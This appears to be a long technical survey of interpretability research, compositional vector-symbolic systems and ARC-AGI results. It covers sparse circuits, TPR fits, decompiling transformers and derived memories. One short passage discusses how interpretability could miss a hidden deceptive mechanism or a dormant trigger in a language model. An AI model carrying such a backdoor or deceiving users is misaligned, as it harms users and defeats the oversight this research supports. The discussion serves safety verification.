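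ARC argues that the field has put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Its researchers think that explaining networks with a few hundred parameters will have to become easy before anyone can explain one with billions. They add that large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so a complete explanation of a language model would have to cover how it does them. The language model may not do them the way the 432-parameter network does, because a large model has room to do the same task with cleaner parts. Developers can also train networks to have fewer connections, as the next section describes. Still, GPT-3 has more than five billion times as many parameters as the largest network that ARC more or less understands.

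The two sides also mean different things by "understanding". Most interpretability researchers want explanations that people can read. ARC expects that a full explanation of a large network could be as long as the network and as hard to understand, and wants an algorithm that can use the explanation to make predictions. That would be enough for verification, where a program can check the argument, but it wouldn't tell a person what the model is computing.

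Looking inside a network doesn't always help with prediction. In experiments Hilton described in 2025, his team estimated how often transformers with one to four layers would output a chosen rare token. The probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. The best method that used the model's internal activations beat plain sampling but did worse than methods that search for inputs likely to produce the token and then correct for the bias this introduces. Those methods don't require an explanation of how the model works.

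Partial findings are better evidence that something is wrong with a model than that nothing is. One confirmed mechanism for deceiving users refutes the claim that a model never deceives them. Failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists when the method gives satisfying insight into a quarter of prompts, and weaker still if the mechanism, like the 2032 trigger, is inactive on every prompt examined. The ambitious approach could in principle rule such mechanisms out, but it hasn't yet worked on trained networks of any size that matters. In mid-2026 a researcher at ARC wrote that the group did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding the structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. He said that solving some simple cases would be a huge win, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

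## Do trained networks form symbol-like structure, and can training be made to produce it?

Training produced several leave-one-out maxima in ARC's ten-number network, though nobody had built them in. Other researchers have looked in trained networks for a more general structure, the role–filler pairs that VSA designers use. If a network already stores information this way, people could read it with the designers' algebra instead of deciphering it neuron by neuron.

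### Fitting roles and fillers to a frozen network

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, test whether a trained network's hidden states are tensor product representations (TPRs), Smolensky's sums of fillers bound to roles. They freeze the network's weights and train a second, much simpler model to imitate its hidden state h from a list of role–filler pairs:

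ĥ = W vec(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here "vec" turns the table of products into one long list. Training adjusts the filler vectors fᵢ, the role vectors rᵢ, the matrix W and the constant b to make ĥ as close to h as possible. The researchers decide beforehand what the roles and fillers are.

Zhang and McCoy started with six small recurrent networks. Three had learned to copy a list of six numbers, and three had learned to reverse it. In each network, an encoder turns the list into a hidden state, and a decoder writes the answer from that state alone. The roles were the six positions, and the fillers were the numbers. To test the fit, Zhang and McCoy replaced the encoder's state with ĥ. The decoder still wrote the right answer for all but eight of the 30,000 test lists (99.97%).

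For language models, they used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The roles were subject, verb and object, and h was the model's final-layer state at the full stop. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in h that ĥ reproduces:

R² = 1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average state.

| Network | R² | Right answers after replacing the whole state |
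|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network, copying | 0.99 | 100% |
| Simple recurrent network, reversing | 0.83 | 100% |
| Gated recurrent network (GRU), copying | 0.93 | 99.9% |
| Three models that turn a sentence into one vector | 0.90–0.94 | Not tested |
| Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B | 0.64–0.74 | Not tested |

If the fit were exact, some methods that researchers already use on language models would follow by algebra. One is the analogy. The lists 3 1 0 and 3 5 0 differ only in second place, so when one state is subtracted from the other, everything else cancels:

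h(3 5 0) − h(3 1 0) = W vec((f₅ − f₁) ⊗ r₂)

Adding this difference to the state for 2 1 7 should give the state for 2 5 7. On six-number lists, this arithmetic picked out the right state 99.2% of the time. Zhang and McCoy then calculated the difference from the fitted vectors instead of running the network on the two lists, and accuracy was at least as high.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one fact from a hidden state, such as the subject of a sentence. With a TPR, they can build the probe without training it. They subtract b, apply an approximate inverse of W, unbind the role and compare the result with each filler vector. These steps are all linear, so they combine into a single matrix. Probes built this way were mostly close to trained ones in accuracy, and they tended to do poorly where the trained ones did. For the first number in a list that a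 GRU had to reverse, the trained probe was right 58.7% of the time and the constructed one 57.3%.

### What the fit leaves out

A good fit is weaker evidence for TPRs than it looks. The sentences contain only 82 different nouns and verbs, while the filler vectors have at least 128 components, so training can produce a W that makes the vectors for "actor" as a subject and "actor" as an object unrelated. A high R² therefore shows only that a hidden state is roughly a sum of vectors, one for each word in its role. To test whether a word's vector carries over from one role to another, Zhang and McCoy left some role–filler pairs out of the training data and found that the fit still worked for those pairs. They describe this experiment as exploratory.

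R² is also a poor guide to behaviour, because it doesn't measure whether the rest of the network uses the part of the state that the fit leaves out. Suppose a network's state is (10s, t), where s and t are each +1 or −1 at random, and its output is t. A fit that captures s and misses t has an R² of 100/101, or 0.99, but a decoder that had to rely on it would be right only half the time. In the simple recurrent network that reverses lists, by contrast, the fit missed 17% of the variation, but the decoder made no mistakes without that 17%.

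Nobody knows whether the language models could run on the fit alone, but Zhang and McCoy did use the fit to change the models' output. After "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a model should continue with "actor". Researchers can make it continue with "linguist" by copying in hidden states from a prompt about a linguist. Adding the fitted difference between the two words to the model's original hidden states had almost exactly the same effect at every layer and position. This is good evidence that the fit captures what changes when the subject changes. But the hidden states kept the quarter to a third of the variation that the fit can't explain, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could run without it.

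For the small recurrent networks, a computer could test whether the fit is faithful on every possible list, since there are only 20⁶, or 64 million. The fit would be faithful in Somani's strict sense if the decoder always gave the same answer from ĥ as from h. Three of the six networks have already failed, since each made at least one error on the 5,000 lists that Zhang and McCoy tested.

### Looking for binding in language models

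Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, work in the other direction, from hidden states to symbols. They gave each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 components, each +1 or −1. They then trained a network with 55 to 71 million parameters to translate a language model's hidden states into VSA records. For the prompt "Denmark:krone = Mexico:", the record should be

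(DENMARK ⊙ KRONE) + (MEXICO ⊙ PESO)

with each component rounded to +1 or −1. Unbinding MEXICO should then give PESO. Across six language models, the probe found the missing word in 83% of cases on average. The models themselves did much worse, and even the best one ranked that word first among its predictions only 48% of the time.

The probe may be supplying some of the answers. Its training examples contained the same word pairs as the test in a different sentence pattern, so it could have learned that Mexico goes with the peso. Bronzini and colleagues trained a second probe on shuffled hidden states, and its output was nearly constant. This shows that the original probe doesn't ignore its input, but it could still detect "Mexico" and "currency" in the hidden state and add "peso" from its own weights. They acknowledge that they can't measure how much the probe contributes. The designers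 also built the binding into the record, so finding it there is no evidence that the language model binds anything by multiplication. For arithmetic analogies, such as "80 is to 160 as 98 is to", the probe found no concepts in about 90% of cases in the two models they examined most closely.

In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) suggests where in a transformer the binding might happen. On this view, keys are roles, values are fillers, and a query unbinds the filler whose role it matches. The residual stream then bundles the results. The algebra is suggestive. If an attention head weighted each value by its raw score instead of applying softmax, its output would be

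Σⱼ (q · kⱼ) vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ) q

The right-hand side is a TPR multiplied by a query, which is how a designer unbinds one. Softmax breaks this equality, and Dhayalkar lists other ways real models depart from it: keys overlap, a single head often does several jobs, attention may spread over many tokens, and later layers mix what earlier ones kept apart. The paper is a proposal, which Dhayalkar calls a conceptual synthesis. It suggests measuring how "VSA-like" each head is. Until someone does that across a real model, the analogy can't support a claim about what the model does.

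### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to compute with the features it stores, which takes far more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove how many more in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. Their network takes yes-or-no features as input, with only a few on at once, and has to calculate m′ new features, such as "feature 3 and feature 8 are both on", using fewer than m′ neurons.

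The lower limit comes from counting. Suppose the task is to rearrange a million features into some particular order. There are 1,000,000! possible orders, and a network of a given design needs different weights for each one. Its weights must therefore hold at least log₂(1,000,000!) bits, or about 18.5 million. At 16 bits per weight, that is 1.2 million weights, enough to fill one square matrix connecting about 1,100 neurons to another 1,100. In general, the number of weights has to grow at least in proportion to m′ log m′, and the number of neurons in proportion to

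√(m′ log m′)

Limits of the same form hold if the network is allowed to get a fixed share of inputs wrong, as long as that share is less than half.

Storing features takes far fewer resources than rearranging them. By the formula for random bundles given earlier, roughly 100 components can store any two of a million features with a 2% risk of error. For a trillion features, storage takes fewer than 200 components, while rearranging them takes at least 1.5 million neurons.

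Adler and Shavit also design a network that comes close to the limit. In the simplest case, where no input contributes to many outputs, each new feature gets its own random set of neurons, called a channel. To compute "a and b", the network adds 1 to every neuron in the channel for each of the two features that is on, and each neuron has a bias of −1. The neurons therefore output ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 if both features are on, and 0 if only one is. Channels overlap, so some neurons receive stray input from other features. The next layer averages over the channel, and a threshold removes the remaining noise. The answers are exactly right with a number of neurons proportional to √m′ log m′. In later work with Dan Alistarh, they found the same technique in small networks that had learned it by ordinary training.

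No neuron in such a network is dedicated to a single feature, but anyone with a list of the channels can read every feature. The lower limit also restricts the length of that list, because one layer of n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features, although it could store exponentially many. The number of features a network can compute therefore grows roughly with its number of weights, so a complete description of what it computes may be about as long as the network, as ARC expects of full explanations.

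These results cover yes-or-no features, only a few of which are on at once. The size of the designed network grows exponentially with the number of features on at once. The limit is weaker if the outputs can come in any order.

A designer who wants readable neurons can give each feature its own neuron. Computing a million pairs this way takes a million neurons instead of a few thousand, but each neuron needs only two nonzero incoming weights. The whole network then has about two million nonzero weights, which is close to the minimum for any network that computes the same pairs.

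### Training with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained wide transformers in which almost every weight is zero. After each training step, the software sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share it keeps shrinks gradually from all the weights to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

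The OpenAI researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, a second algorithm learns which parts of the model it can freeze at their average activation, looking for the smallest set of remaining parts that still reaches a target loss. The target is usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. At any given target, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

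The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a much later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so at the end of the string it attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

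Another circuit decides whether a list of numbers in Python should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to mean a list within a list. Gao and colleagues worked out from this description how to fool the model. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, which is less than a single bracket gives among 10. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list caused the opposite error. The 0.15 target had not revealed these counterexamples.

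Two of the circuits they examined by hand were messier. The variable-tracking circuit, which determines whether a variable holds a set or a string, uses parts with 100 connections to the rest of the network. They doubt anyone could find it without examples of the task. Many concepts in the harder circuits were still spread over several neurons that also do other work.

The circuits also may not be faithful. The pruning algorithm scores a set of parts only on how well it does the task, so it may find a set that gets the right answer in a way the model normally doesn't. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiments and found evidence that this happens. Gao and colleagues call freezing parts at their averages an imperfect test and think full confidence requires a stricter one. The bracket predictions are better evidence of faithfulness,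 because they came true in the unpruned model, but they cover only one circuit.

### What sparse training costs

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues expect better software to reduce this, but say sparse networks of this kind are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. Computer chips multiply large blocks of numbers quickly, and zeros scattered through a block save little time. The researchers also had trouble keeping models readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights. For a fixed number of nonzero weights, making the model wider improved both its predictions and its circuits. Gao and colleagues think readable models as capable as GPT-3 should be possible, but not ones as capable as frontier models. They also say capable models may do complex tasks in ways that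 have no simple description.

For this reason, they tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense model, with translators called bridges linking the two at every layer. Training rewards the pair for predicting text correctly even when a calculation starts in one model and finishes in the other. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change through a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect. Each test changed one signal on one task, so the results show that the bridges translate those signals, but not that the two models work alike throughout.

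Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a separate model. They approximate each weight matrix W of a finished network by a product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can switch these units off one at a time, as they do with neurons. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in the smallest GPT-2, then adjusted the nonzero numbers to correct the accumulated errors. The resulting model predicted text as well as one trained sparsely from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, and needed less than 1% as much training text. Its circuits were about as good as the other model's on two of four tasks and clearly better on the other two.

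However, about a third of the weights in both models were nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so the comparison provides little evidence about networks that sparse. The final adjustment also trained the new network to predict text rather than to copy GPT-2, so a circuit found in one may not exist in the other. Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters.

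Dense models may also be easier to decompose than the theory of superposition suggests. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in feed-forward layers are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons. If each behaviour involves few neurons, researchers may not need sparse training just to find small circuits. But a neuron in a small circuit for one task can still do something unrelated in another.

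### One weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do other things elsewhere. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore ask when a weight matters across all the text the model processes. They set one weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the predictions change most. A language model then writes a short Python condition that describes those places. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the condition is that the current word is "import" or "from".

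To test a condition, they remove the weight, then restore it only where the condition is true and, separately, only where it is false. The condition passes if the first restoration repairs at least 75% of the damage and the second at most 25%. It must also be false for at least half of the text, since a condition that is always true would explain nothing.

The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights sampled from the feed-forward layers that passed. A weight passes reliably if its average score over ten new pieces of text is clearly high enough.

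| Model | Passed once on new text | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same design | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. Sparse training raised the share of explainable weights about sixfold, but nine in ten still lacked a reliable explanation. Among weights with a large effect, about a quarter could be explained. Some of the unexplained weights may have a clear function that the method can't express, because its conditions cover only a few neighbouring words and can't capture, for example, "inside an open string".

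Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that a condition describes when a weight matters, not what it computes. Proving something about the network would require knowing both, as well as how thousands of weights act together. The tests remove only one weight at a time, so they can't reveal cases where two weights can substitute for each other.

### Training a transformer to become a program

A stricter method restricts training to networks that people can convert into programs. Dan Friedman, Alexander Wettig and Danqi Chen did this in 2023 with Transformer Programs. As in Tracr, each variable has its own place in the residual stream and can take only a fixed set of values. An attention head reads a few variables and matches each value of its query variable to one value of its key variable. Training determines which variables and values the head uses.

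Choices like these are all-or-nothing, so the training algorithm can't adjust them in small steps. Friedman and colleagues replaced each choice with a set of probabilities, which training can shift gradually. After training, their software picks the most probable option for each choice and writes the network out as Python code. The final network and the code compute the same function by construction, apart from rounding, so a proof about the code is also a proof about the network.

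Of the methods in this section, this one gives the strongest link between a learned network and a program, but its restrictions make learning harder. It found working programs for small problems such as sorting short lists and recognising balanced brackets, but its accuracy fell with longer lists and more symbols. The code can also be hard to follow, because nobody chooses what its variables mean and some of its steps are large lookup tables.

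### Recovering a program afterwards

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* describes a way to extract a program from a transformer trained without such restrictions. The method first rewrites the whole network exactly as a program in D-RASP, a variant of RASP, and then removes as much of the program as possible.

The exact rewriting follows every path through the network. The program starts with two variables, one for the symbol at each position and one for the position itself. Each attention head then produces a new variable from every existing one, and each feed-forward layer adds one more. In a model with four heads per layer, the program has 11 variables after the first layer and 1,406 after the fourth. The translation is exact only if layer normalisation behaves like a fixed linear map, but it actually rescales each vector according to how spread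 out its components are. In tests, replacing it with a fixed scale usually made little difference in models that work on inputs longer than those in their training data.

To shorten the program, they train switches that turn off variables and connections that have little effect on the output. They also try to replace the remaining tables of weights with simple named operations, such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query". They accept the shortened program if, on at least 90% of inputs, it makes the same predictions as the original network at every position that counts.

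Short programs came out of small networks trained on several well-studied tasks:

- To find the most common symbol in a string, the recovered program counts how often each symbol occurs and picks the largest count.
- To copy a string, it looks for the place where the current symbol appeared before and outputs the symbol that came next.
- To handle brackets nested up to a fixed depth, it keeps count of the opening and closing ones.

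All these networks had learned solutions that also work on longer inputs. The method did not find short programs for networks that fail on longer inputs. This fits the conjectured link between short RASP programs and success on longer inputs, but the search could also have failed because those networks contain some other orderly procedure that D-RASP expresses badly.

An engineer could extract a program and prove it correct if it belongs to the class of D-RASP programs that use rounded numbers and no position variable. The researchers prove that this class computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP, the language for which Jiang and colleagues have automatic proofs covering strings of every length.

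But the proof would apply to the program, and the 90% threshold allows the network's output to differ from the program's on up to one input in ten. To extend the proof to the network, the engineer would have to bound the effect of everything the second step removed, on every input. Unexplained error causes the same problem for compact proofs. A proof about the program from the first step would also apply to the network if layer normalisation really is linear, but that program has thousands of variables and tables of learned numbers, so it is no easier to verify than the original weights.

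## How far behind in capability are hand-composed systems, and why?

The Alignment Research Center's hand-built networks beat its trained ones, but only on tasks that people already knew how to do. Comparing general capability requires problems whose solutions the designers didn't know in advance.

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence (ARC-AGI), which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, is a collection of such problems. François Chollet introduced it in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid and get every cell correct. No two tasks share a rule, but all the rules draw on basic ideas about objects, numbers, geometry and goals. Joffe and Eliasmith put human performance at about 85%.

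### A solver built from vectors

In November 2025, Joffe and Eliasmith published what they believe is the first ARC-AGI solver to use a VSA. It describes each object in a grid by three vectors, for its colour, centre and shape. Each of the ten colours has its own vector. For positions, the solver extends the numbering scheme ONE, ONE ⊛ ONE and so on to two dimensions:

φ(x, y) = X^x ⊛ Y^y

Here X³ means X ⊛ X ⊛ X, and a Fourier transform extends the definition to powers that aren't whole numbers. Binding adds positions, because X² ⊛ X³ = X⁵. The solver moves an object three cells to the right by binding the object's centre to φ(3, 0). A shape's vector is a bundle of its cells' positions, measured from the object's centre.

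Solving a task takes three steps.

1. **Explain the examples.** The designers wrote six definitions of an object, such as "a connected group of cells of one colour", and 11 operations, such as recolouring, moving and filling in. For each object in the second grid, the solver finds the most similar object in the first grid and looks for operations that turn one into the other. It then chooses the simplest set of actions that accounts for all the examples. In one task, four blocks come together to form a hollow square. "Move by (5.5, −1.5)" explains only one of the eight objects in the finished grids, while "place at (1, 1)" explains two, so the solver uses placing.
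2. **Learn when each operation applies.** A single artificial neuron compares an object's vector v with a learned vector w and outputs the probability σ(k(w · v − c)), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training on the task's own examples sets w, the steepness k and the threshold c. Since w is the same kind of vector as v, people can read it as a picture of a typical object to which the operation applies.
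3. **Apply the rules** to the new grid.

Apart from these small networks, people supplied everything in the solver, and it needs no training before it sees a task.

### The scores

The solver did well on two collections of simpler tasks. It solved 94.5% of tasks in Sort-of-ARC, where the answer is always to move the objects of a certain colour or shape by one cell, and 83.1% in 1D-ARC, where each grid is a single row. On ARC-AGI-1, the original version of the test, it solved 10.8% of the 400 public training tasks and 3.0% of the 400 public evaluation tasks, which are harder.

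The table compares the evaluation scores with those of other systems. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version from 2025, whose rules usually combine several steps.

| System | Type | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joffe and Eliasmith's solver | VSA with hand-written operations | 3.0% | 0.0% | None |
| AlexNot | Symbolic program with no neural network | None | 13.3% | $0.000035 per task |
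| Vakde's transformer | Small trained network | 44% | 7% | $0.67 in total |
| L-VARC | Trained network, 18 million parameters | 50.6% | 6.7% | None |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Frontier model | 98.5% | 93.8% | None |
| GPT-6.2 | Frontier model | 98.5% | 95.8% | None |

The last two rows, from November 2026, come from *Results*, the score table of ARC Prize, which runs the test. An earlier ARC Prize table did include costs, and shows how quickly trained models improved. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had the top score in that table, 8.6% on ARC-AGI-2, at $1.93 per task.

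The frontier models' scores aren't strictly comparable with the others. ARC Prize usually tests them on unpublished tasks, while the developers of the four smaller systems tested their own work on public tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* cautions that the organisation can't verify self-reported scores. But these differences are unlikely to explain a gap between 3% and 98.5%.

The small trained networks make a fairer comparison because they attempted the same 400 tasks. *Language-Guided Abstraction for Visual Reasoning* (Ye, Wang and Wang, 2026) treats each task as turning one image into another. Its network, L-VARC, first trains on other tasks and then adjusts part of itself to the examples in each new one. It solved about half the tasks with one attempt at each. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half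 on a single gaming graphics card. Both networks first trained on many other puzzles, from which they could learn common kinds of rule. Joffe and Eliasmith had to build that knowledge into their system's operations.

Another hand-designed system has scored higher than the VSA solver. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, which searches for a short program that reproduces the examples, guided by hand-written pattern-matchers. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks, and the VSA solver solved none. Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with the neural system that won the 2025 ARC Prize competition, and the pair scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard. The winner had scored 24.0% alone, so AlexNot may solve some puzzles that the trained system misses, though the two scores may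 come from different tasks.

### Raven's matrices

Hand-composed systems do much better when their designers know what kinds of rule to expect. In 2023 Michael Hersche and colleagues at IBM Research and ETH Zurich published a neuro-vector-symbolic architecture (NVSA) for RAVEN, a large collection of computer-generated puzzles modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid with the last panel missing, and the solver chooses it from eight candidates.

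A trained network converts each panel into a vector, which the system compares with a list of known vectors. Each vector on the list binds together the attributes of one possible object, so five shapes, six sizes and ten colours require 300 vectors. The comparison gives a probability for each attribute value. The system then uses vector algebra to test each of its rules. For example, if it represents 2 by binding two copies of a vector and 3 by binding three copies, binding the results together gives the vector for 5. A row with 2, 3 and 5 objects fits the rule "the first two add up to the third". The system applies the most probable rules to work out the missing panel, then picks the candidate closest to it.

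NVSA solved 87.7% of RAVEN puzzles, compared with about 84% for people in the original RAVEN study. Its vector calculations were also about 100 times faster than an earlier symbolic method for the same reasoning.

The designers specified in advance the attributes (number, position, shape, size and colour), their possible values, and the four families of rules that generate the puzzles. Under these rules, an attribute stays constant, rises or falls in steps, follows addition or subtraction, or takes the same three values in every row. Training only had to teach the network to recognise the objects. An ARC-AGI solver can't rely on such a list of attributes and rules.

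This knowledge protected NVSA from a flaw in the RAVEN test. Each wrong answer in RAVEN differs from the right one in a single attribute, so the candidate most similar to the others is usually correct. CoPINet, a trained network, scored 91% on RAVEN but only 46% on I-RAVEN, a version with wrong answers designed to avoid this flaw. NVSA scored 88.1% on I-RAVEN, almost the same as on RAVEN, because it works out the missing panel before comparing it with the candidates.

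Trained networks can also do well on the corrected puzzles. The Scattering Compositional Learner, which Yuhuai Wu and colleagues published in 2020, scored about 95%. Composition's advantage is clearer when the test goes beyond the training data. In 2025 Giacomo Camposampiero and colleagues, from the same line of research at IBM, made the puzzles longer, widened the range of values and added uncertainty about what each panel contains. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.6% to 17.0%, and that of DeepSeek R1 from 80.6% to 23.2%. The accuracy of ARLC, a VSA system that learns its rules within a template its designers chose, fell only from 98.6% to 88.0%. All three systems received descriptions of the panels instead of images. Both language models date from early 2025, so this experiment doesn't show that composition still has an advantage over the best trained models.

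### What explains the gap?

The 1D-ARC results support the explanation that hand-composed systems are behind because people have to write their knowledge by hand. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver scored at least 90% on 14 of the 18 types of task. Two of the four exceptions, Flip and Mirror, require reflecting an object. None of the solver's 11 operations does this, and it scored 12% on Flip and 28% on Mirror. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 70% on Flip but did worse than the solver on every other type.

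Adding a reflection operation would be easy, but the next unfamiliar task may need a different operation. A longer list also makes the search harder. With 10 operations there are 1,000 possible sequences of three, and with 150 there are more than three million. Joffe and Eliasmith note that other researchers have written sets of operations large enough for all existing tasks, but these may still not be enough for new ones.

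Missing operations are only some of the gaps in the solver's knowledge. It considers each object separately, so it struggles with rules that compare one object with another. It scored 32% on a 1D-ARC task type that requires comparing sizes, even though recolouring is on its list of operations.

The solver can also reproduce examples without finding the real rule. On the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, it reproduced all the examples in 134 tasks but got the new grid right in only 12. One of its operations can draw any single-coloured object anywhere, so the solver can often reproduce an example by simply describing the answer, which doesn't help with a new grid.

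Perception is a poor explanation for this gap. Each cell of an ARC-AGI grid is given as a number from 0 to 9, with no blur or noise. The closest thing to a perceptual problem is deciding which cells form an object. On the shape-completion tasks in ConceptARC, a collection organised by concept, the solver got only 3.3% of the test grids right. Perception is a much bigger obstacle with photographs and handwriting. NVSA and Spaun both use trained networks to recognise images.

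Rich Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" offers a more general explanation. Sutton looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built in what they knew about the problem, which helped at first. General methods that could use more computation, namely search and learning, eventually did better. For language models, the gains from computation are regular enough to predict. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a model's error L in predicting text falls with the amount of training computation C roughly as

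L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computation therefore reduces the error by about 11%. (The formula does not predict scores on tests such as ARC-AGI.)

Extra computation helps a VSA solver less. Longer vectors reduce the chance of misreading a symbol, and a longer search tries more combinations of operations, but neither adds kinds of operation that the solver's designers left out.

However, the amount of computation can't explain why Joffe and Eliasmith's solver scored so far below a network that cost 67 cents to train and run. Learning from other puzzles made a large difference even on a tiny budget. Scale better explains the rest of the gap, since the two small networks got about 7% on ARC-AGI-2, where frontier models get more than 90%. Better methods also contribute. The winner of the 2025 ARC Prize competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).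 Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the next winner scored 91.25% with a system that runs offline, and that a network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

The hardest explanation to test is that hand composition has received far less money than training. Vakde's transformer was one person's project, so a large budget isn't necessary to beat the VSA solver. But Vakde could use chips, software and network designs that an entire industry had paid for, and VSA researchers have nothing comparable. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, was an expensive attempt to record common sense by hand as logical statements. Yuxi Liu's 2025 history estimates that it took $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Cyc did not produce general intelligence, but it was not a neural system and had no way to learn from images or text on a modern scale,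 so its failure is weak evidence about what the same money would achieve with VSAs.

The ARC-AGI results therefore support missing knowledge as a cause of the VSA solver's low score, and rule out noisy perception and the amount of computation as the main causes. They can't separate the effect of learning from the effect of decades of investment in tools for learning.

### A derived memory that scaled

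One component designed by Eliasmith's group has been used in large language models. In 2019 Aaron Voelker, Ivana Kajić and Chris Eliasmith introduced the Legendre Memory Unit (LMU), which stores the recent history of a signal in a few numbers. They derived its weights mathematically instead of training them.

Let u be the signal, θ the length of history to remember, and m the list of numbers in the memory. The LMU follows the equation

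θ dm/dt = Am + Bu

where the derivation fixes every entry of A and B. With two numbers in the memory, the equations are

θ dm₀/dt = −m₀ − m₁ + u

θ dm₁/dt = 3m₀ − 3m₁ − 3u

To recover the signal from a fraction r of the window ago, where r is 0 for now and 1 for θ seconds ago, one calculates

m₀ + (2r − 1)m₁

Suppose the window is 10 seconds long and the signal rises by 1 every second. When the signal reaches 100, a settled memory holds m₀ = 95 and m₁ = −5. The formula gives 95 + 5 = 100 for the current signal and 95 − 5 = 90 for the signal ten seconds ago, and both are exactly right. Substituting m₀ and m₁ into the equations confirms that the formula's results stay right. The right-hand side of the first equation is −95 + 5 + 100 = 10, so m₀ rises by 1 every second, as the signal does. The right-hand side of the second is 285 + 15 − 300 = 0, so m₁ stays the same.

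The memory represents a signal with the coefficients of Legendre polynomials, a standard set of curves. Two coefficients can describe a straight line, and more can describe faster changes. Designers can calculate the memory's error in advance for a signal of any given frequency.

Voelker and colleagues kept A and B fixed and trained the network around them. The LMU did better than other recurrent networks of the time on a test of reading an image one pixel at a time in scrambled order.

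In 2020 Albert Gu and colleagues generalised the derivation in a framework called HiPPO. A designer chooses how much weight to give each part of the past, and HiPPO derives a fixed matrix that maintains the best polynomial fit under that weighting. The LMU is one case. Another weights the whole history equally, and Gu and colleagues proved limits on its error.

S4, which Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré published in 2021, starts with a HiPPO matrix and trains it along with the other weights. This can break the guarantee, as the two-number memory shows. Suppose training changes the first coefficient, the −1 in front of m₀, to −0.9. If the signal has been 10 for a long time, the memory now settles at about m₀ = 10.5 and m₁ = 0.5. The recovery formula still gives 10 for the present but gives about 11 for the start of the window. The altered memory may help the network predict text, but the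 formula no longer recovers the signal's history correctly.

S4 had departed from the derivation even before training. The equation for equal weighting divides the rate of change by the time elapsed, and S4 left out that division. Gu and colleagues worked out in 2022 that the simplified version keeps a history that fades exponentially.

| Design | Where the matrix A comes from | What is guaranteed about the memory |
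|---|---|---|
| LMU (2019) | Derived and fixed | It describes the last θ seconds, with a calculable error |
| HiPPO (2020) | Derived and fixed | It holds the best polynomial fit to the past, under the chosen weighting |
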